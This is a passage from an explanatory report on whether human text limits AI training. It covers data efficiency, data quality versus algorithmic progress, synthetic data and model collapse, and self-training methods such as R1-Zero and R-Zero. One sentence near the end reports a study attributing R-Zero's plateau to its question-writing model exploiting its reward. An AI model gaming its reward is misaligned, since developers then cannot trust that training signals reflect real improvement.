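- They used much stronger weight decay, a setting that continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then kept improving, though towards a limit.
- They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Three such models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model happens to pick up different useful patterns.

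They estimated that with both changes and unlimited computation, developers could match the best result from ordinary methods with 5.17 times less text. A single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit, so users wouldn't have to run all eight models.

Others have since found further gains. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that, after a few weeks of work by the company, an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the text from the model during training, which had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text.

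These experiments used at least 200,000 times less text than was used to train Llama 4 Scout. Kim and colleagues predict from their trends that the gains would persist with more text, but such a large extrapolation doesn't justify confidence. If a fivefold gain held at that scale, it would delay reaching the limit in the projection above by two years, and a tenfold gain would delay it by almost three.

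A one-off improvement therefore only delays the point at which training sets reach the size of the stock of human text. To stay below it indefinitely, developers would have to improve data efficiency about 2.3-fold every year. Villalobos and colleagues think this is possible, because better methods have been reducing the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about 2.5 a year. They don't know how much of that reduction came from needing less data.

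If AI itself finds much more data-efficient methods, as Forethought thinks it could, human text might limit today's training methods without limiting later ones.

### What children show about data

Children learn to talk from very little language. A child typically hears a few million words a year, and probably fewer than 100 million by age 13. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens, or about 1/300,000 of the training set of Llama 4 Scout.

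But children take in much more than words. Nature reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a person would need 170,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens used to train a typical large model, and that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through their eyes. He concluded that training on language alone will never produce human-level AI.

Vision can't explain most of the difference, though, because children born blind also learn to speak fluently. They still touch things, act on the world and talk with people who respond to them. They also start with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how to convert that into a number of tokens.

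Children and language models also learn different things. A 13-year-old can't summarise tax law or translate between forty languages, and much of a model's training text supplies that kind of knowledge. A more efficient learner might need to read about a law once rather than a thousand times, but it would still have to read about it. The comparison with children suggests that AI could learn skills from far less text, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could learn facts that way.

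Current methods still use data far less efficiently than a child does. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, somewhat more than a 13-year-old has heard. Even with unlimited computation, their best method would only match ordinary training on about a billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on roughly that much text in 2018, and it could not hold a conversation.

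## How much past progress came from better data

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment on why language models had become so much cheaper to train since 2019. Forecasters usually call such savings algorithmic progress, and many expect AI to speed it up by inventing better algorithms. But developers also got better at choosing which human text to train on. If that accounts for most of the savings, an AI that only invents algorithms will gain less than those forecasts assume.

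### Seven years of recipes and seven years of data

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked a public dataset and a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. A recipe consists of the network's design, the method for adjusting its parameters and the training settings. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 dataset came from scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han then trained small models with different combinations of old and new recipes and datasets, including all 49 pairs at one scale.

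They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, rather than by loss, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. They then worked out how much less computation a newer recipe or dataset needed to match a given score. At their largest scale, 10^19 arithmetic operations, six years of better data cut the computation 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 15-fold, or by about a third each year. Multiplying the two figures would give 44-fold, so the gains partly overlap.

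"Better" here means better for these benchmarks. One of the datasets, the Pile, includes patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings. It did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because the benchmarks don't cover any of those things.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it mainly made much larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that small experiments can't show. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 600,000 times as much computation as their largest runs. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, since a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

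### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, mostly from experience. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design. He attributed the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes a great deal of mathematics, code and exam-style questions generated by models to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. He suggested that Llama 2 would probably still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 more accurately, but nobody tests models on these.

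Millidge also cited the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had annual revenue of about a billion dollars. He saw this reliance on specialists as a return to the expert systems of the 1980s, except that specialists now supply worked examples instead of rules. The need for so much specialist material made him expect human-level AI slightly later than he had before.

Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't separate data quality from quantity, because Qwen3 also trained on many more tokens. Millidge proposed a cleaner test, training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data with the same amount of compute, and said he would bet that the data mattered more. Patel and Han ran nearly the same test and found that it did at their scale.

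### Epoch's 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64. Their central estimate implies a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

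In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out which inventions produced that progress. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones. Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference.

They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of a notable model in 2023, and combined it with their other estimates:

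- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers saved 352-fold.
- The Chinchilla scaling law corrected an earlier rule that had led developers to train large models on too little text. This saved 3.7-fold.
- Everything else they counted saved about 2.6-fold.

Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,400-fold, and Epoch's figure is 6.5 times as large. Because the savings multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two account for 88 per cent of the total.

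Both savings grow as training runs get larger, so measured progress can continue without any new inventions. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines developers who switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the size of their models. By 2025 the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs would be much larger, and Epoch's method would count the increase as algorithmic progress.

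The 352-fold figure is uncertain, though. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Critics also object that the paper tested only a handful of innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 use dozens of others. One of its authors replied that most of those came after 2023, when the period under study ends.

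Ho largely accepts the criticism of his estimate. His current best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year across all training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain this, and thinks better data and the effects of scale both played an important part.

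### Why the results seem to disagree

Patel and Han found that data mattered most, while Gundlach and colleagues attributed nearly everything to two changes in how developers build and size models. The results conflict less than they seem to, because neither experiment could detect what the other found. Patel and Han's comparison began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excluded the switch to that design, the largest saving Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also chose the best model size for each combination, which removed the benefit of the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets. The remaining gains from model design are modest in both studies, at 3.7-fold in one and less than tenfold in the other.

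Epoch's 2024 estimate also depends on its choice of measure, which was loss on standard collections of text, or how poorly a model predicts that text. If a developer replaces half of a model's web pages with textbooks, the model may score much better on science benchmarks without getting any better at predicting ordinary web pages. Better data therefore probably explains little of the 22,000-fold figure. Most of its benefit would be additional to that figure, in abilities that loss on a fixed text hardly measures.

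The falling cost of matching GPT-2 offers a rough check. Training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. A program called nanochat now trains a model with the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a reduction of about 600-fold. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. He didn't measure these factors separately, but his guesses fit Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than algorithms at this scale.

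### Whether selection still helps large models

A developer with little computation can train on only a small part of the web, so choosing the best part helps. With more computation, the developer must either accept worse pages or repeat the good ones many times. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that keeping the top 3 per cent of a large web collection worked best at 10^20 operations, and the top 30 per cent at 10^23. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend of this kind after allowing for random variation between runs, so the pattern is uncertain.

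Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether developers should filter at all. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token set of raw web text, each keeping between 2 and 50 per cent of it. They then trained models of various sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version for as long as training helped. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text after enough training. Large models even benefited from extra web pages with their words shuffled, perhaps because these pages still showed which words occur together.

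They project that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version of a 240-trillion-token web collection at about 10^30 operations. That is more than 100,000 times the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so filtering should remain useful for years. But selection may help the largest models less than the 12-fold gain from better data in small models suggests. If so, as models grow, they depend less on how well developers choose human text and more on how much of it there is.

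### Data work as research

The main counterargument is that improving data is itself a kind of research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that many past improvements came from training models on different datasets and keeping whichever worked best. Automated researchers could run the same tests, so even if past progress came mostly from data, AI could still speed up future progress.

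Greenblatt also distinguishes the science of making good datasets from paying experts to write examples. He estimates that if each company had limited its spending on these examples to about $100 million a year, AI progress would have been less than 25 per cent slower. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that large payments to data suppliers don't prove that progress depends on that spending.

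Several groups tested in 2026 whether agents can do this work. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. Each agent had ten attempts and saw the trained model's scores after each one. The best agent's selections achieved 59 per cent of the improvement from training on the whole pool. Two methods designed by human researchers achieved 52 and 54 per cent, and the best of ten random selections achieved 45 per cent.

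The agents mostly adjusted the proportions of different data sources and rarely tried a new approach, even when they had research papers to consult. When Kang and colleagues required them to adapt a published method at each step, one agent combined two ideas into a selection rule that beat the human-designed methods while using a tenth as much data. On average, agents given more than ten attempts kept improving up to fifty attempts.

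Results for pretraining text are weaker. In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs that selected 2.6 per cent of a large web collection, which NVIDIA had already curated carefully. After 200 rounds of trial and error on a tiny model, the best programs gave lower loss than human-designed filters for models of up to 900 million parameters. But they reduced loss by less than 0.2 per cent compared with picking pages at random, and that advantage disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. Further selection may bring little gain when people have already selected the text well.

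Agents also struggle to learn from the results of their own experiments. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 16 hours each to create data that would improve a fixed model on one of six benchmarks. The agents beat their first valid attempt in 58 per cent of cases. But when they kept going after their best result, their final attempt was worse than that result 78 per cent of the time. A company can keep the best version, so the later attempts waste computation but don't undo the gain.

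Writing new training tasks is harder still. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing new tasks similar to existing ones, each with a program to check the answer. No agent scored above 20 out of 100 with a 45-minute limit, mainly because most tasks were too easy or too hard for the model they were meant to train. The strongest agent did much better when given four times as long, at about the same cost per usable task. The agents' weakness is therefore inefficiency, which more computing power or better models could reduce.

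### Improving a successor without new human text

If agents compressed six years of work on model recipes into six months, with the same chips and no new human text, Patel and Han's figures suggest a further 3.7-fold saving, unless the agents also found ways to improve the data. A forecaster who credited recipes with all of the 15-fold saving in Patel and Han's experiment would instead expect another 15-fold saving.

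If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the largest past savings kept growing because companies kept buying more computing power. With a fixed number of chips, even very inventive AI agents would miss much of that growth. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast under those conditions, and concludes that this could prevent an intelligence explosion. It attributes the slowdown to a shortage of computation rather than data. A new design as important as the Transformer could still bring a large saving on existing chips, but it might look unremarkable in small experiments.

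Better filtering of human text can raise a training set's average quality towards that of the best text people have written, but never above it. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown in progress when AI passes this limit, but notes that data in many areas has been approaching it for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the limit's effect is probably small.

Much of the data Millidge credited was written by models or made to teach particular skills. If such data drove recent progress, AI might continue that progress without any new human text. Ho suggests that better training environments alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't know how far they could take it.

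## Training on text written by models

Developers who run short of human text can use synthetic data, which is training material that a model has written or altered. It is cheap, and developers can generate as much as they need. But the model that produces it learned from human text, so a successor trained on its output might only gain the same knowledge with extra mistakes. Experiments have found that synthetic data can greatly improve a model or seriously damage it, depending mainly on what else is in the training set.

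### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each after the first on text written by the one before it. They began with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on for nine generations.

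The researchers measured how badly each model predicted real articles, using a score called perplexity. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse than that. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original articles into every round of training, performance declined only slightly.

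This loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse, and it starts with rare content. A model generates a finite sample of text, so an unusual fact may not appear in the sample, and the next model then can't learn that fact. The experiment probably exaggerated the effect, because its models generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, which leaves out unusual text.

A bell curve shows the same process without a language model. Take 100 measurements from a bell curve with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Fit a new curve to them, draw 100 new measurements from that curve, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood fit, which *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses in a similar example, measures distances from the sample's own mean. The points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fitted variance is too small by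 a factor of

(*n* − 1)/*n* = 99/100 = 0.99.

After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37 per cent. After 500 rounds it is less than 1 per cent.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance removes this bias, but it doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to the sample size. Chance errors multiply from one round to the next, so a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves the variance at 99 per cent of its starting value. The average over many runs stays the same because the variance grows very large in a few of them.

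Suresh and colleagues also calculated how long words survive if each model copies the word frequencies in the previous model's output. By their formula, a word that appears once in the original text has about a one-in-six chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that appears a hundred times is almost certain to survive. Ten generations of commercial models would take years, so sampling alone poses little danger to common knowledge. Facts recorded in only one or two places are much more vulnerable.

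### Keeping the human text

Developers can keep their human text when they add synthetic text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive small language models, starting with a collection of simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each one's output replaced the previous dataset, but later models were as good as the first or slightly better when the researchers added the output to all the existing data.

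They explained the difference with a simple linear model, in which the error can be calculated exactly. If the model trained on real data has an error of 1, the error after *n* rounds depends on what happens to the old data:

- If new synthetic data replaces the old data, each round adds the same amount of error, and the total is *n*.
- If the training set grows each round but is entirely synthetic, the total is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows slowly but without limit.
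- If new synthetic data joins the real data and all earlier synthetic data, the total never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulation does not always work this well. In the same study, a program that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on only real data.

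The "real" children's stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Keeping the original data in the training set prevented collapse, whether or not people had written that data. AI developers can easily do the same by keeping the web pages they have already collected. But this only limits the error, and synthetic text has to make models better if it is to replace human text.

### Rewriting web pages

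By 2025 the most common way to make synthetic pretraining text was to have a model rewrite existing web pages, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI. The report lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers said they used or benefited from this method.

At Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare rewritten web pages with ordinary ones (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the pages either as encyclopedia-style text or as questions and answers. For the same model size and number of tokens, training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on ordinary ones. But with large training sets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than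 ordinary pages alone. The best share of rewritten text was about 30 per cent.

The rewriting model doesn't have to be very capable. An 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from presenting a page's content more clearly, and little from knowledge the rewriting model adds. The ordinary pages in this comparison were unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from removing clutter, which a good filter could also do.

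*BeyondWeb* reports a similar gain for a mixture of 40 per cent rewritten and 60 per cent ordinary text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of this mixture matched the benchmark scores that the same design reached after 180 billion tokens of web text, so it needed 7.7 times fewer tokens. However, DatologyAI rewrote pages from a carefully selected collection, whereas the web text was barely filtered. Compared with a mixture containing NVIDIA's rewritten pages, which also came from selected sources, the model needed 2.7 times fewer tokens.

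Rewriting adds to the stock of human text but also depends on it, because every rewritten page starts from an existing one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much rewriting can add to a fixed amount of web text. They trained on the original pages and up to 32 rewrites of each, repeating the data as often as was useful. This was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much web text, and further rewrites added little. Joining the rewrites of a page into one long document, or inserting explanations into the page, raised the figure to 1.8.

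A 1.8-fold gain would postpone the data wall by less than nine months at the growth rates in the earlier projection of the text supply. Rewriting can save a lot of computation when web pages are plentiful, but it does much less for a developer who already repeats a limited supply as often as is useful.

### Generated textbooks and stronger teachers

A model can also write new textbooks, exercises and stories from a short prompt. This requires much less human text as input, but the results are less reliable. Kang and colleagues prompted a model with keywords from random web pages to write textbook chapters. Training on these chapters alone gave much higher loss than training on web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web pages alone only after about 20 billion tokens, and for small models and training sets the best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent.

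Training on model-written text looks better when measured by benchmarks. Cosmopedia is a public collection of 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from prompts based on web pages. In DatologyAI's comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 per cent Cosmopedia and 60 per cent web text scored 55.8 per cent across 14 benchmarks. Training on the same number of tokens of web text alone gave a score of 53.5 per cent. Kang and colleagues measured loss instead, which can miss such gains. DatologyAI also found that simple summaries of web pages worked about as well as Cosmopedia, so the textbooks probably help mainly by packing more information into each token.

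In distillation, a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output. The children's stories in the accumulation experiment came from an earlier project of this kind, which showed that models with fewer than 10 million parameters could learn to write simple, coherent English. Microsoft's early Phi models had under 2 billion parameters and trained on a mixture of web text and textbook-style synthetic text. They outperformed models up to ten times their size with a fraction of the training computation. Microsoft's developers later acknowledged that training on so much synthetic text can make a model less accurate on facts and more likely to invent them.

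A model trained on a stronger model's output needs little human text of its own, because the stronger model has already learned from trillions of tokens of it. This method, called distillation, lets other developers catch up cheaply, but the company with the best model has no better one to copy. To get ahead by training on model-written text, that company would have to improve a model using that model's own output.

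### A model that checks its own answers

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested whether a model can do this without a stronger teacher, an answer key or any tools. They took about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming from an existing collection and discarded the answers. A 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote up to eight solutions to each question. The same model then checked each solution for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness, up to five times each. It trained only on solutions that passed every check.

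In mathematics, the model's score rose by 10 percentage points on one competition test and by 6.7 points on another. It also improved in science and programming. In programming, filtering the solutions was essential, because training on all of them made the model worse than before. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, made smaller and less consistent gains, perhaps because it was worse at judging its own work.

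The model did get some outside help. Someone had chosen the questions, and Lee and Liang used separate tests with known answers to decide which version of the trained model to keep. This help didn't show the model how to solve any particular training question. The paper covers only one round of refinement, on models that had already been trained extensively, so it doesn't show that the gains would continue over many rounds.

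### The data-processing inequality

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule out gains from self-training. Let *X* be the facts that a model should learn, *D* its training data and *Z* the trained model. If everything the training process learns about *X* comes from *D*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The same holds if the model writes new text and a successor trains only on that text, so the successor can't contain more information about *X* than its predecessor did. Suppose nobody recorded whether it rained in a certain village on a certain day. A model could write a million diary entries about that day, and its successor still wouldn't know.

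Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use this limit to argue against runaway self-improvement. They add that a model trained to reproduce its predecessor's output is optimized only to match it, so if it ends up different, nothing in the process makes the difference an improvement. They think self-improvement also requires a way to test proposed changes against something other than the model's own preferences.

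### What a verifier adds

One reply is that useful self-training does include such a test. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, add an outside signal *S*, such as the result of running a program, to the inequality:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *D*).

The last term is the information about *X* that the signal adds to the data. The model makes varied attempts, and the signal selects the good ones. If the signal adds no information, the original limit applies.

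The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a model that inferred a user's requirements and judged whether answers met them. When they repeatedly trained it on its own previous judgements, it became stricter each time and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. A biased verifier can similarly steer training in the wrong direction. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this in a simple statistical model, where the benefit of filtering depends on the verifier's bias and selectivity, and on the amount of synthetic data.

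This reply is strongest where the signal comes from the physical world. A machine could run a laboratory that measures how a new drug affects cells, and the measurements would add facts that no existing text contains. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and say the problem is that a system might lose contact with anything that could prove it wrong, "not that humans have left the loop".

They also show that the share of outside data can fall towards zero without losing its corrective effect, provided it doesn't fall too fast. In their simplest model, the part of an initial error that remains after each round is 1 minus that round's share of outside data. If the share is a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the fraction left after *t* rounds is

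1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *t*/(*t* + 1) = 1/(*t* + 1).

After 99 rounds, 1 per cent of the error remains, even though outside data makes up only 1 per cent of the last round. This calculation leaves out the sampling errors that cause model collapse.

A verifier can't be the whole explanation, though. A proof checker applies fixed rules, and every theorem it accepts already follows from the axioms, so its verdicts give no new information to a learner that knows the rules and has unlimited time. Yet programs learn a great deal from proof checkers, and Lee and Liang's model improved even though it was its own verifier. These learners lacked the computation to work out what followed from information they already had.

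### What computation adds

The data-processing inequality doesn't account for limits on a learner's computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes a measure that does. For each program that can predict a dataset within a fixed computing time, the measure adds the program's length to the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the program with the smallest total is the dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The remaining bits look random to such a learner.

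Unlike Shannon's measure of information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone. Finzi and colleagues showed this with rows of black and white cells that change step by step, following a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict what a row would look like after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under another, the result looked random and they learned nothing. Under a third, they kept finding more structure as training continued. The three rules are almost equally short, so the difference comes from the patterns that appear when a computer runs them.

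The order of the data matters too. The same researchers trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One listed the moves before the final position, which is then easy to work out. The other put the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players had got there. The model learned more structure from this harder task, and after further training it was much better at judging how far ahead a player was, though no better at chess puzzles. Changing the format can therefore help a model learn more from the same facts, which may be part of why rewritten web pages are useful.

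*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an earlier measure, predictive V-information, as expressing the same idea, and gives the example of physics simulations. Physicists already know the equations, but running a simulation reveals consequences they could not have seen from the equations alone. AlphaZero learned chess strategy from the rules in the same way.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn from data, not whether that structure is true or useful. A detailed history of an imaginary country could have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues warn that training on high-epiplexity data doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. Computation also can't supply a fact that doesn't follow from what the model already has, such as whether it rained in the village. It can add much more in mathematics and programming, and in any field where published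 data holds answers that nobody has worked out.

Both replies apply to AI research. A training run's code, data and random settings determine its result, so the result adds almost no information in Shannon's sense. But nobody can reliably predict the result without doing the run, and an AI researcher can use the score to judge whether an idea worked. An AI could learn a lot about building better AI this way without any new human text, but each lesson would require computing power.

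## Learning to reason by trial and error

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that had learned to solve competition mathematics by trial and error. DeepSeek gave a base model problems and scored its final answers with a program, but provided no worked solutions to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues argue in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that copying human solutions caps a model's performance, partly because people rarely write down the checking and second thoughts behind their solutions.

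### How R1-Zero learned

For each question, training went through four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gave each attempt 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for using the required layout.
3. The training software compared each attempt's score, *r*, with the scores of the whole group: *A* = (*r* − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
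4. It then adjusted the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive *A* became more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely.

In simplified form, the last step increases the average of *A* × log *p* over the 16 attempts, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to an attempt. The full rule also limits how much one update can change the model.

Suppose that four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the right layout. Each correct answer gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its *A* is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

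This method, called group relative policy optimization, has since become the standard one for such training, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training updates. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human competitors. Its responses grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for either.

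People still supplied the questions and the correct answers. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions averaging 122 tokens each, or about 3.2 million tokens. That is less than one four-millionth of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the base model's pretraining text. DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not easily check them.

But the pretraining text mattered a great deal. Guo and colleagues say it contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They think training on this text enabled the base model to produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

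R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of more readable examples that people had checked. An early version of R1 scored 59.0 per cent on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of examples, so it may not be evidence that human examples hold a model back. After more training, the finished R1 reached 79.8 per cent, slightly better than R1-Zero.

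### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written questions as well. One model both set the problems and solved them. It wrote a short program and an input, and a computer ran the program to find the output. The model then had to work out whichever of the three was missing: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program.

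The model earned a reward of 1 − *s* for setting a problem, where *s* is the share of its own attempts that solved it. It earned nothing if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, so hard but solvable problems earned the most. The only example Zhao and colleagues gave the model was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Absolute Zero started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that specialised in code. The model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Among comparable models that had practised on human-written problems, the best scored 48.6 after using 57,000 of them. The Absolute Zero model's mathematics score rose by 15 points to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Several models that had practised on human-written mathematics problems still did better at mathematics, with the best scoring 45.8.

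In mathematics, no program can check the answer to a new question unless someone has already worked it out. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a majority vote instead. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that wrote mathematics questions and a Solver that answered each one ten times. The most common answer counted as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agreed with it, the Challenger's basic reward was

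1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|,

which is highest when the Solver agrees with itself half the time. The Solver then practised on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

The project page for *R-Zero* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 49.2 to 54.7 on mathematics tests over three rounds, with 4.2 points of the gain coming in the first. More rounds eventually made the models worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and a 4-billion-parameter model declined after three. The majority answer is less likely to be right on harder questions, and the method cannot correct a mistake that most of the Solver's answers share.

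Several later studies found similar problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that Absolute Zero and R-Zero both often plateau quickly and may then decline, because models reinforce their own biases and drift towards familiar problems. *R-Diverse* finds that R-Zero's questions look varied but keep returning to the same underlying patterns. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau to the question-writer exploiting its reward. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, kept improving for weeks in a game whose rules always identified the winner.

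The "zero data" in these papers' titles refers only to the last stage of training. The Qwen3 base models had already trained on trillions of tokens, so the Challenger had trained on a vast number of mathematics questions before it wrote any of its own. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the approach to programs that answer questions by searching for information. It uses no human-written questions or answers, but human writing still reaches the model through the search results.

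### Measuring what the base model could already do

These methods might give a model new abilities, or they might only make it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If they only improve reliability, an AI that trains itself this way will eventually reach the limits of what it learned from human text.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If each try has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

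1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.98^256 = 0.994). Someone who asked it only once would almost certainly conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem.

Suppose that this base model has a 2 per cent chance on every problem in a test. Training raises the chance to 60 per cent on four-fifths of the problems but reduces it to zero on the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

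| Tries per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
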